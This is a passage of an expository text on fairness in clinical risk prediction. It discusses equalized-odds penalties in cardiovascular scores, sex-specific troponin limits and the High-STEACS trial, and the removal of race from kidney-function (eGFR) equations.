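The penalty applied at scores of 7.5% and 20%, the cut-offs at which American guidelines recommend that doctors consider statins and high-intensity statins, respectively. The 7.5% cut-off balances benefit and harm only if patients with that score have a real risk of 7.5%. The researchers estimated the real risk at both cut-offs for people whose data they had not used in training.

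| Version of the score | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Real risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Corrected by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalized odds penalty | 4.2% | 43.6% |

With the penalised score, doctors who followed the guidelines would offer statins to people at 5% risk and might withhold high-intensity treatment from people at 35%. The 43.6% figure has a 95% interval from about 33% to 54%, but even the lower end is far above 20%. The penalty did narrow some of the gaps it targeted. The standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates at the 7.5% cut-off fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points, and the model ranked patients almost as well as before. The harm comes from doctors reading the score as a risk and applying fixed cut-offs to it.

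Correcting the score by group improved calibration at the 7.5% threshold but increased the standard deviation of the missed-case rates there from 2.0 to 3.8 points. At the 20% threshold, it made calibration worse for some groups. For Black men, the real risk at that score went from about 17% to about 27%, possibly because few people had such high scores.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a similar split in simulated patient records. Separate thresholds for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 of their runs, while recalibration by group reduced it in only 19. Because the data are artificial, the result shows how the methods behave in simulation and is not evidence about real patients.

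Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah studied fairness methods on three large hospital datasets in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020). They predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions within 30 days, and tried three definitions of fairness across race, ethnicity, sex and age. *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, reports that reducing the differences between groups lowered performance on several measures and could make predictions worse for everyone.

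### What the gap measures

Critics of equal error rates say that a group's error rates depend on how risk is spread within the group as well as on how doctors treat its members. Suppose 1,000 healthy people with almost no risk move into group A. The group's false positive rate falls from 36% to 17%, although its original members are treated as before. In group B, sensitivity is low because most of the ill people look much like the healthy majority on everything doctors can measure.

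A calculator for urinary infections in small children shows that a large change in error rates can have little effect on expected outcomes. Doctors use it to estimate a child's risk of infection, and they take a urine sample by catheter if the risk is 2% or more. The first version included race, which a later version replaced with the child's history of infection and the length of the fever. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 292 children. The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children fell from 44 to 14 percentage points, and the advice changed for 34 of the 112 Black children, mostly from no catheter to catheter. Yet the expected value of the outcomes was 0.950 on a scale from 0 to 1 under both versions, and the small change in the difference between the groups was not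 statistically significant. The scale is based on the prices of visits, tests and drugs, so it leaves out pain and any lasting harm from a missed infection. The two versions might differ on a scale that included them.

Defenders of equal error rates reply that missed cases are the most important harm. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* compares only sensitivity across groups for this reason. Roy and colleagues do the same for sepsis, citing a study in which survival fell by roughly 7.6% for each hour that patients in septic shock waited for effective antibiotics. But the threshold formula already includes the harm of a missed case, so a greater harm is a reason to lower the threshold for everybody. If treatment helps a true case more than 11.5 times as much as it harms a non-case, doctors should treat everyone at 8% risk in both groups. Sensitivity then rises to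 95% in group A and 84% in group B, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 11 without a group-specific threshold.

A second reply is that unequal care distorts the risk data, as it did for the care-management algorithm. This is just as serious a problem for equal error rates, because researchers calculate sensitivity from the same records and cannot count ill people who were never diagnosed. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* therefore advises against equal-error criteria where the recorded outcome may be biased.

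People who learn that a test misses two-thirds of the ill in their group, but only a quarter in another, may lose trust in it and stop coming for tests. A calculation that covers only patients already in the clinic omits this loss, which could justify accepting a somewhat lower expected benefit. However, equal sensitivity would send 314 more people in group B for treatment, 92% of them unnecessarily, and that could also reduce trust. A screening programme could measure the effect on attendance before it changed its thresholds.

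### Levelling down

A designer can also match sensitivity by making group A worse off. If doctors turn away 223 of the 400 people at 20% risk in group A, sensitivity falls to 32% in both groups and the rule satisfies equal opportunity. Group A loses 223 units, about 45 more of its ill members go untreated, and nobody in group B is better off. The levelling-down objection is that a demand for equality alone can be met by harming some people and helping no one.

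No one openly proposes such a rule, but a training penalty can have a similar effect, because a model can shrink the gap between groups by predicting less accurately for the group it predicts well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure carries this risk. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) derives the best decision rules under various fairness constraints and identifies cases where a constraint leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

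One answer is to change the goal. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an egalitarian goal, which is to minimize the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, from a maximin goal, which is to do as much as possible for the worst-off group. Harming group A does nothing to advance the maximin goal. Maximin is a sensible goal for a group's health but a poor one for its sensitivity, because maximizing sensitivity in group B would mean treating all 1,000 of its members, who would then lose 380 units in total.

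### When a gap is a useful warning

Hardt and colleagues treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. They construct two artificial cases with identical statistics. In one, the score relies on group membership itself, and in the other it relies on something like income, which affects the outcome directly and happens to differ between the groups. A check that uses only scores, outcomes and groups cannot distinguish the two cases.

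An investigator can first calculate how large the gap should be if the scores are calibrated. In a calibrated group, the expected number of cases is the sum of the scores, so the expected sensitivity is the sum of the scores above the cut-off divided by the sum of all the scores. For group B that is 20/62, or 32%, which matches what doctors observe. If they observed 20% instead, the score would be underestimating risk below the cut-off or overestimating it above, and recalibration would be the remedy.

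A gap in sensitivity that the scores fully explain can still be a sign of missing information. Suppose that a new blood test divides the 400 people at 8% risk in group B into 200 at 14% and 200 at 2%. With the same 10% threshold, doctors now treat the 200 at 14% and find 28 more cases. Sensitivity in group B rises from 32% to 77%, slightly above group A's, and the group gains 80 units, whereas it lost 63 under the lottery. Hardt and colleagues want to create an incentive for this kind of improvement.

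A model may also perform worse for one group because of how the illness is defined. Hoche and colleagues studied a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care up to 12 hours ahead, using records from a hospital in Bern. The model caught only 48% of the episodes in neurological patients, the worst result of any clinical group. Circulatory failure was defined partly as a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg, but doctors use drugs to keep neurological patients' pressure higher, so the definition did not suit this group. Raising the limit by 10 mmHg for neurological patients increased the share caught to 63%, but results for respiratory patients became slightly worse. Recalibrating the scores by group and training separate models had not helped.

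The same model missed 23 more episodes among 1,000 men than among 1,000 women with the same number of episodes. Hoche and colleagues considered this difference acceptably small, although it was statistically significant. In smaller datasets, even a large difference can be due to chance, because the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of ill people in the group, not on its total size. With 62 cases, a measured sensitivity of 32% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so a 10-point difference between two such groups could easily be chance.

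## Sex-specific troponin limits in the diagnosis of heart attack

A randomised trial in ten Scottish hospitals tested a lower cut-off for women in the main blood test for heart attacks. The test measures troponin, a protein that helps heart muscle contract and leaks into the blood when the muscle is damaged. After a heart attack, the level starts to rise within two or three hours, peaks after 12 to 24 hours and can stay high for weeks. Doctors call damage detected this way myocardial injury. It counts as a heart attack (myocardial infarction) only if a shortage of blood to the heart muscle caused it. Sepsis, heart failure or a clot in the lung can also raise troponin.

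Healthy people have a little troponin in their blood, and women have less than men. Early tests could seldom detect these low levels, but modern high-sensitivity tests measure them in more than half of healthy people. Mair (2026), in *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, says the obvious explanation for the difference is that women have smaller hearts, and adds that sex hormones may play a part. According to Mair, ethnicity has no significant effect on troponin limits.

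### How laboratories set the limit

Researchers usually choose a cut-off by checking a test against an independent way of making the diagnosis. Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026), in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, explain that this is impossible for troponin, because there is no gold standard for diagnosing a heart attack without it. Laboratories instead measure troponin in people with no known heart disease or risk factors and set the limit at the level that 99% of them fall below. Most blood tests use the 97.5th percentile, but troponin has a higher limit because so many other illnesses raise it. Doctors also look for a rise or fall between two samples.

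The choice of percentile affects how many patients are classed as having myocardial injury. Among 9,833 young patients in *Cardiac Troponin Thresholds in Children and Young Adults*, 18% had myocardial injury when the limit was the 99th percentile for their age group, and 23% when it was the 97.5th. The 99th percentile is also hard to estimate. In a sample of 300 healthy women, only three have results above it, so one or two unusual readings can move the limit.

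A laboratory can set one uniform limit by pooling healthy men and women, or it can set a limit for each sex. For Abbott's high-sensitivity troponin I test, the uniform limit is 26 nanograms per litre (ng/L), and the sex-specific limits are 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. Under the uniform limit, fewer than 1% of healthy women and more than 1% of healthy men test above the limit. Under the sex-specific limits, 1% of each sex do, so the false positive rate is equal, but only among healthy people.

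The gap between the male and female troponin limits depends on the test, as the values listed in *A Wearable Infrared Sensor for Detecting Non-ST Segment Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes* show.

| Test | Limit for women (ng/L) | Limit for men (ng/L) | Women's limit as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott troponin I | 16 | 34 | 47% |
| Roche troponin T, fifth generation | 14 | 22 | 64% |
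| Siemens Atellica troponin I | 39 | 54 | 72% |

Mair notes that Roche's sixth-generation troponin test gives readings two to four times as high as the fifth-generation test does, so nobody can interpret a troponin number without knowing which test produced it.

### A woman with a reading of 22 ng/L

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. Her first reading on the Abbott troponin test is 14 ng/L, and a few hours later it is 22 ng/L. A hospital can send some patients home after one very low result, and *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* (MIMS, 2024) describes a study in which a single rule-out level of 5 ng/L was safe for both sexes. Her first reading is above that level, so she has a second test whichever upper limit the hospital uses. The 57% rise between the readings suggests new heart damage. Mills and colleagues consider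 injury more likely to be long-standing if the change is below 20%.

| Limit in use | Woman with 22 ng/L | Man with 22 ng/L | Man with 30 ng/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 26 | No injury | No injury | Injury |
| Sex-specific: 16 for women, 34 for men | Injury | No injury | No injury |

Under the sex-specific limits, she has acute myocardial injury. With her chest pain, this makes a heart attack the likely diagnosis, and the next step is usually coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Under the uniform limit, the same two readings do not count as injury, so she does not meet the official criteria for a heart attack, though her doctors may still investigate because of her symptoms.

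If a woman's troponin level is above the female limit but below the higher shared limit, a missed heart attack can leave her without the treatment that would prevent another. A mistaken diagnosis may put her on drugs that make bleeding more likely, and Mills and colleagues point out that a diagnosis can also affect a patient's insurance, travel cover and job. The lower limit is worthwhile if enough of these women have a treatable condition and receive treatment for it.

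### The High-STEACS trial

The Scottish trial, High-STEACS, included 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack or a closely related condition, 47% of them women. Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) analysed the results for each sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. The trial had a stepped-wedge, cluster-randomised design. Every hospital switched from the old procedure to the new one, and the researchers randomised whether it switched earlier or later.

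In the first phase, which lasted at least six months, doctors used an older troponin test with one limit for both sexes, 40 ng/L at seven hospitals and 50 ng/L at the other three. In the second phase, they used Abbott's high-sensitivity test, with limits of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. Laboratories ran both tests on patients' samples throughout, but told doctors the result of only one. The researchers could therefore identify first-phase patients whose injury only the new test had detected, and compare them with similar second-phase patients whose doctors saw the new test's result.

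The new test and limits raised the number of women with detected injury by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991, and the number of men by 6%, from 5,068 to 5,369. The old test and limits would have detected injury in 16% of the women and 20% of the men in the trial, compared with 22% and 21% under the new ones.

Two doctors then reviewed the records of patients with injury to decide its cause, and they agreed on a diagnosis for 1,270 of the 1,470 newly identified women. Of these, 401 (32%) had a type 1 heart attack, in which a clot forms on a diseased artery wall. Another 195 had a type 2 heart attack, in which another illness starves the heart of oxygen. The rest, more than half, had injury without a heart attack. Among the women whom the older test had already identified, 52% had a type 1 heart attack.

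Treatment became more common for both sexes, but the gap between them remained.

| Patients with myocardial injury | Women, first phase | Women, second phase | Men, first phase | Men, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography | 18% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| Stent or bypass surgery | 10% | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| New prescription for two anti-clotting drugs | 22% | 26% | 36% | 43% |
| New prescription for a statin | 11% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
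| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year | 18% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

After the change, women with injury still received roughly half as much treatment as men, partly because more of the women had injury without a heart attack, for which these treatments may not be appropriate. But even among patients with a type 1 heart attack in the second phase, 35% of women and 57% of men had a stent or bypass. Women with injury were also seven years older on average, but the difference in treatment appeared among younger patients too.

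The main outcome was another heart attack or death from cardiovascular disease within a year. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and the timing of the switch, the estimated rate of these events in women was 11% higher after the change (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.33), but the data are compatible with anything from 8% lower to 33% higher. For men the hazard ratio was 0.85 (0.71 to 1.01).

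The result for women does not rule out a modest benefit. The newly identified women had 195 (23%) of the 857 events among women with injury. If diagnosing them had prevented a fifth of their events, the total would have fallen by only about 5%, giving a hazard ratio of roughly 0.95, well within the confidence interval.

Lee and colleagues think the most important explanation is that many women did not receive treatment. Of every 100 newly identified women, about 32 had a type 1 heart attack. At the 35% rate for women in the second phase, about 11 of the 100 would have received stents or bypass surgery. The real figure was probably lower because doctors treated newly identified women less often than the others. In TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, an outside commentator argued that outcomes will not improve unless doctors use the information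 to lower these women's risk or find out its cause.

Women may also gain less from some treatments. In High-STEACS, a stent or bypass was associated with 49% lower odds of another event in men and 10% lower odds in women, and the reduction in women was too small to distinguish from no effect. The comparison is unreliable because doctors choose whom to treat, and the treated patients may already have been healthier. But if the difference is real, it weakens the case for a lower threshold for women, since a group that gains less from a treatment should have a higher threshold for it.

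### A new test and new limits at the same time

High-STEACS cannot show the effect of the sex-specific limits alone, because each hospital adopted them at the same time as a more precise test and lower limits for everybody. The limit fell from 40 or 50 ng/L to 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men.

Lee and colleagues grouped the 1,470 newly identified women by whether their readings were above or below the uniform limit of 26 ng/L. At least 569 (39%) had readings above it, so the new test would have identified them with a uniform limit too. A uniform limit would also have added men with readings between 26 and 34 ng/L, so the higher limit for men explains some of the difference between 42% for women and 6% for men.

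The rise in treatment is also hard to attribute to the new limits. The share of patients with heart injury who had angiography rose by eight percentage points in each sex, although the new limits identified few additional men. Doctors may have become more willing to investigate all patients, either because they trusted the new test or because practice was changing anyway.

Two larger comparisons are under way, and the Canadian trial CODE-MI comes closer to isolating the effect of a lower limit for women. Zhao, Izadnegahdar and colleagues (2020) note in *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* that hospitals commonly apply one high-sensitivity limit to both sexes. In their stepped-wedge trial, planned for 30 hospitals, each hospital switches to a lower limit for women, and the researchers compare diagnosis, treatment and outcomes. The trial leaves out patients whose electrocardiogram (heart tracing)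 shows ST elevation, because they need urgent treatment whatever their troponin level.

*DANSPOT* describes the Danish trial of the same name, which covers 22 of the country's 23 clinical centres. The researchers measured troponin in healthy Danish blood donors with five tests and used the results to set limits for each sex. Danish hospitals are now switching to these limits in stages. The new limits are both sex-specific and based on a Danish population, so it will be hard to separate the effects of these two changes in the trial.

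*Sex- and population-specific 99th percentiles of troponin* (2024) reports the Danish limits and states that there is only sparse evidence that such limits are clinically useful. Neither CODE-MI nor DANSPOT appears to have published its outcome results yet. In 2026, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* listed CODE-MI as active but no longer recruiting, and Trials.co's *A Study of Population and Sex-specific Troponin Cutoffs* still listed DANSPOT as recruiting.

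### The Fifth Universal Definition

In August 2026, without waiting for the two trials, the European Society of Cardiology, the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and the World Heart Federation published the Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, written by Mills and colleagues. It defines acute myocardial injury as a rise or fall in troponin with at least one value above the 99th percentile for the patient's sex. A heart attack requires this injury and other evidence that the heart was short of blood, such as typical symptoms, changes on the electrocardiogram or signs on imaging.

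The previous definition of heart attack, from 2018, recommended sex-specific troponin limits but did not require them (Zaman, Makarious and colleagues, *The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction*, 2026). These limits are now part of the criteria for every kind of heart attack. Mills and colleagues say this is to avoid "systematic bias" and the under-recognition of injury in women. The World Heart Federation, in *A new definition of heart attack* (2026), also expects the change to help doctors recognise heart attacks in women.

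There is strong evidence that healthy women have lower troponin than healthy men, and for the newest troponin T test the women's limit is half the men's. There is also good evidence that lower limits identify more women with heart injury, but evidence that this improves women's health is missing. Nicholas Mills, who chaired the task force for the European society, was also an author of the High-STEACS analysis. The new definition lists the effect of sex-specific limits on treatment and outcomes as a question that still needs research.

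Mair is more sceptical. In several studies of emergency patients, sex-specific limits reclassified few people and brought no net clinical benefit over uniform ones. One plausible reason is that women with a suspected heart attack are on average ten years older than men. Troponin rises with age, which may cancel out much of the difference between the sexes. Differences between tests may also explain some of the conflicting results. Mills and colleagues say that sex-specific limits had less effect with the older troponin T test than with troponin I because the older test could not accurately measure the low levels of many healthy women.

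Supporters of the definition can answer that it is meant to define injury, not to improve treatment. If "abnormal" means a level that only 1% of healthy people exceed, a shared limit of 26 gives the word different meanings for women and men. That is a good reason for laboratories to report sex-specific limits, but it does not show that doctors should start investigation or treatment at those limits, as they often do.

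The task force also accepts uniform cut-offs for other decisions. European guidelines recommend rapid testing over one or two hours to decide who can go home and who needs admission, using the same troponin cut-offs for both sexes. Mills and colleagues reason that these cut-offs sort patients by risk, whereas the 99th percentile defines heart injury.

### Equal percentiles and equal risk

Under the argument for a single risk threshold, a woman at her limit and a man at his should have about the same chance of a heart attack. Equal percentiles among healthy people do not guarantee this. For a patient of a given sex with a troponin reading x,

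odds of a heart attack at x = odds before the test × f₁(x) / f₀(x),

where f₁(x) is how common the reading is among tested patients of that sex who are having a heart attack, and f₀(x) is how common it is among those who are not. The healthy 99th percentile determines none of these quantities. Even f₀ describes people who came to hospital with symptoms, many of them old or ill, and their troponin levels are generally higher than those of healthy volunteers.

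Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men have suspected heart attacks. At the rates found in High-STEACS, about 9% for women and 12% for men, 900 of the women and 1,200 of the men would have a type 1 heart attack. Suppose also that 2% of patients have readings just above the limit for their sex, whether or not they are having a heart attack.

| Patients just above their own limit | With a heart attack | Without | Chance of a heart attack |
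|---|---|---|---|
| Women, just above 16 ng/L | 18 | 182 | 9% |
| Men, just above 34 ng/L | 24 | 176 | 12% |

The limits of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men mark the same percentile for each sex but correspond to different risks of heart attack. A single risk threshold of 12% would put the women's limit somewhat above 16 ng/L. It could instead put the limit below 16 if readings just above 16 were more typical of women having heart attacks than readings just above 34 are of men having them.

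The trial's figures give only a rough check. Among newly identified patients with an agreed diagnosis, 32% of women and 40% of men had a type 1 heart attack, which fits the example. But these percentages cover very different ranges of readings, starting at 16 for women and 34 for men, and they are not risks at the cut-off itself.

The rates of later events support sex-specific limits. Within a year, 13% of the newly identified women and 14% of the newly identified men had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease. The rate was about 13% for women on either side of the uniform limit of 26 ng/L, so that limit did not separate women at low risk from those at high risk. Among patients below the limit for their own sex, only 2% of women and 3% of men had an event. Lee and colleagues conclude that the higher limit for men did not wrongly exclude men who needed treatment.

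These results have limitations. Only 301 men were newly identified, and the interval for the comparison between the sexes runs from about half the risk to 68% more. The low rates below the limits are averages that include many people with hardly any troponin. A closer test would compare women and men with the same reading, say 22 ng/L, and patients just below each limit with patients just above it. Patients at high risk of later events also do not necessarily have a treatable condition. For example, a woman whose troponin is raised by heart failure may be in danger, but a stent might not help her.

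Sex is also a stand-in for other features of the body. If the main cause of the difference is heart size, some women with large hearts have naturally higher troponin than some men with small ones. A limit based on heart size would fit both groups better, but emergency doctors seldom know a patient's heart size when the blood result arrives, whereas they nearly always have the patient's sex on record.

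### Age, and models that use all the information

Troponin also rises with age, and Mills and colleagues consider this age difference as important as the one between the sexes. Among patients with a possible heart attack, one in three of those over 75 has a raised level, compared with one in 20 of those under 50. For the fifth-generation Roche test, Mair puts the healthy limit for people over 70 at more than twice the limit for people under 50. If different healthy levels justify different limits for women and men, the same reasoning seems to call for different limits at different ages.

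Mills and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for not adopting age-adjusted troponin limits. Age is continuous, so any age bands would be arbitrary, and a patient's limit would change on a birthday. Most studies that manufacturers submit to regulators include too few young and old people to set reliable limits for those groups, and no manufacturer has sought approval for age-adjusted limits.

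Sex-specific limits allow for women's smaller hearts, which are not a disease, but higher troponin in old age may partly reflect undiagnosed early heart or kidney disease. An age-specific limit could therefore treat early illness as normal. Adding a lower limit for women also finds more cases, while raising the limit for older people finds fewer, and a missed heart attack is usually worse than an unnecessary test.

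The new definition requires sex-specific troponin limits and leaves age-adjusted limits for further research, although the evidence of clinical benefit is better for age-adjusted limits. According to Mair, higher cut-offs for older patients make a positive result more reliable, and doubling the uniform limit for patients aged 65 and over greatly reduces false diagnoses.

Troponin limits would also need a third adjustment, for kidney function, in addition to sex and age. The usual level of troponin doubles when the kidneys filter half as much blood, so doctors would need a separate limit for each combination of sex, age band, stage of kidney disease and troponin test. A statistical model can account for all of these factors without a table of limits. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes one such model, CoDE-ACS, which estimates the probability of a type 1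 heart attack on a scale from 0 to 100. Its inputs are one or more troponin readings, age, sex, other illnesses and the time since symptoms began.

The developers built CoDE-ACS with data from 10,038 patients and tested it on 10,286 others from seven studies. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with a heart attack and one without, the model would give the higher probability to the one with the heart attack about 95% of the time. It classified 61% of patients as low-probability, compared with 27% under fixed troponin thresholds, and 99.6% of that group did not have a type 1 heart attack, so more patients could go home early. These figures measure how well the model sorts patients, but only a trial could show that using it improves their health.

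A hospital using CoDE-ACS could apply the same probability threshold to everyone. The troponin reading that reaches this threshold would still differ between a woman and a man of the same age, so the limits would in effect be sex-specific. But a 50-year-old woman with sudden chest pain and an 85-year-old woman with kidney disease would get different probabilities from the same reading of 22 ng/L, whereas both are above the fixed limit for women of 16 ng/L. The threshold could also depend on the decision, low for repeating a blood test and higher for angiography.

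The model needs to be calibrated separately for women and men, and overall accuracy does not show whether it is. Calibration is hard to check because the diagnoses themselves may be biased. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing doctors in High-STEACS may have missed type 1 heart attacks in women, who had angiography about half as often as men. A model trained on those diagnoses, like the diabetes models that rely on recorded diagnoses, could underestimate women's risk without anyone noticing. Researchers could test for this by offering the same heart imaging to a random sample of women and men with slightly raised troponin, whether or not their own doctors would have ordered it.

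## The race coefficient in kidney function and its removal

From 1999 until the early 2020s, American laboratories adjusted estimates of kidney function for race. Because the adjustment was built into the estimate, the cut-offs looked the same for everyone. A typical laboratory report gave two values for one blood sample, one for Black patients and a lower one for everybody else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access, With Pranav Garimella*. The higher value could delay a Black patient's diagnosis or placement on the transplant list. It could also make the patient eligible for a drug that doctors withhold when kidney function is low.

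### From creatinine to eGFR

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors state it in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size, and a rate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, which is impractical in routine care. Doctors therefore use an estimated GFR (eGFR), usually calculated from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

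Creatinine also depends on how much of it the body makes. A muscular young man has more than a frail old woman with equally good kidneys, so the equations include age and sex. The first widely used equation came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study in 1999 and also included race. Its later version multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients. In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published a more accurate equation, with a coefficient of 1.159. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), the 2009 equation is

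eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 (if Black).

A 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dl has an eGFR of 18.4 if he is not Black and 21.4 if he is. For women, the equation divides creatinine by 0.7 instead of 0.9, then raises the result by 1.8%.

### What the coefficient was based on

The CKD-EPI group estimated its coefficient from ten studies in which researchers had measured GFR directly. Of the 8,254 participants, 2,601 were Black. Their measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher (95% interval 14.4% to 17.0%) than that of other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. Without the coefficient, the equation would have underestimated their kidney function.

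The usual explanation for the difference in creatinine was muscle mass. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) quote the MDRD researchers' claim that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons" and call it a misconception without evidence. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (2021) tested explanations of this kind in 1,248 adults with kidney disease, using data on genetic ancestry and 24-hour urinary creatinine. According to *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, leaving race out made the estimates less accurate, and the error remained after the researchers allowed for other influences on creatinine. The difference in creatinine therefore seems to be real in American studies, but muscle mass does not fully explain it.

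Even a real average difference between groups is a crude basis for adjusting one person's result. The equation had two categories, Black and not Black, and raised every Black patient's estimated kidney function by 15.9%, regardless of their build or ancestry. None of the ten studies used to develop it had a representative sample of the population.

### The hidden threshold

American patients can begin to build up waiting time for a donor kidney once their eGFR is 20 or below. Because a low value is the sign of illness, multiplying the estimate by 1.159 made the criterion stricter for Black patients. They qualified when

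1.159 × s ≤ 20, which is the same condition as s ≤ 17.3,

where s is the estimate without the coefficient. Under the older MDRD equation, the equivalent cut-off was 16.5. In terms of the blood test, a 55-year-old man qualified at a creatinine of about 3.3 mg/dl if he was not Black and at about 3.7 if he was.

The delay depends on how fast the kidneys fail. A patient who lost 3 units of eGFR a year would take about 11 months to go from 20 to 17.3. Obayemi and colleagues cite a modelling study that estimated a median delay of 1.9 years. Besides losing time in the queue, a delayed patient could end up in worse health, because patients who avoid dialysis (cleaning the blood by machine) or need it only briefly generally do better in the long term, as a kidney specialist explains in UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022).

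Whether Black patients had to be sicker than others to qualify depends on whether the coefficient was right. If it was, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 17.3 had a real GFR of 20, the same as anyone else at the cut-off. If Black and non-Black people with the same creatinine have the same kidney function, the real GFR was 17.3 and the rule was unfair by the single-threshold argument. To settle the question, researchers had to compare the estimates with measured GFR in people whose data they had not used to build the equation.

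### The race-free equations of 2021

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the main US patient and professional bodies for kidney disease, set up a joint task force on the race coefficient. The society wanted race removed from the equations and said any replacement "must not differentially introduce bias, inaccuracy, or inequalities". After ten months the task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

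The CKD-EPI group had built the new equation from the same 8,254 people by fitting the model again without race. For a man with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dl it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

The 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 now has an eGFR of 19.8 whatever his race, between his two old values. The group then tested three versions on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 other studies. The table gives the median error compared with measured GFR, where a plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function.

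| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30% of measured GFR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race coefficient | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, coefficient simply dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |

The 2009 equation did overestimate Black patients' kidney function, as critics of the coefficient said, but by much less than 15.9%. Some hospitals dropped the coefficient, which produced a larger underestimate. The 2021 equation splits that error between the groups, underestimating kidney function for Black patients and overestimating it for everyone else. The gap between the groups' errors was about 3 units under the 2009 equation. It is 7 to 8 units under the new creatinine equation, about the same as when the coefficient is dropped, so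 the new equation does not meet the society's own standard.

The gap in error between Black and non-Black participants is a more robust finding than the error in either group. Laboratories measure GFR in different ways, and when the CKD-EPI group corrected for this, the 2009 equation's estimates were accurate for Black participants and too low for the others, but the gap stayed the same. Changing the proportion of Black people in the development data also shifted error from one group to the other without closing the gap.

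The new equation also affects who qualifies for a transplant list. Suppose the 2009 equation with its coefficient was exactly right for both groups, as it was on average in the data used to build it. A 55-year-old man who reaches 20 on the 2021 equation then has a real GFR of 21.6 if he is Black and 18.7 if he is not. These are implied thresholds in Foryciarz and colleagues' sense, and they now favour Black patients. The validation data suggest that the old equation overestimated Black patients' GFR by roughly 4%. If so, the Black patient's real GFR would be about 21 rather than 21.6, and the old rule made Black patients wait until their real GFR was about 19 instead of 20. Both estimates are rough, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the validation data had a measured GFR below 30.

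Errors for individuals can be much larger than these averages. With each of the three equations, between 10% and 15% of people in each group had an estimate more than 30% away from their measured GFR. For a patient whose measured GFR is 20, an error that large means an estimate below 14 or above 26.

### Diagnosis, referral and drug doses

The CKD-EPI group projected the effect of the new equation on American adults, using blood tests from a national health survey.

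| Adults, in millions | Black, 2009 equation | Black, 2021 equation | Others, 2009 equation | Others, 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 4.56 | 5.18 | 25.17 | 22.02 |
| eGFR below 60 | 2.08 | 2.72 | 14.75 | 11.34 |
| eGFR below 30 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.81 |

About 620,000 more Black adults and about 3.15 million fewer people in other groups would be diagnosed with chronic kidney disease. Black Americans have much higher rates of kidney failure, so earlier diagnosis could benefit them greatly. However, some of those newly diagnosed would have healthy kidneys, and some of the 3.15 million would lose a correct diagnosis. About 290,000 fewer non-Black adults would have an eGFR below 30, a common reason to refer a patient to a kidney specialist.

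Overestimating or underestimating kidney function can harm patients when doctors use eGFR to set drug doses. Suppose a drug's label tells doctors to halve the dose when eGFR is below 30. For a 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dl, eGFR falls from 32.1 under the old equation to 29.6 under the new one, so his dose is halved. For a non-Black man of the same age with a creatinine of 2.4, it rises from 29.1 to 31.1, so he gets the full dose. If the old estimates were closer to the truth, the Black man now gets too little of the drug and the other man too much.

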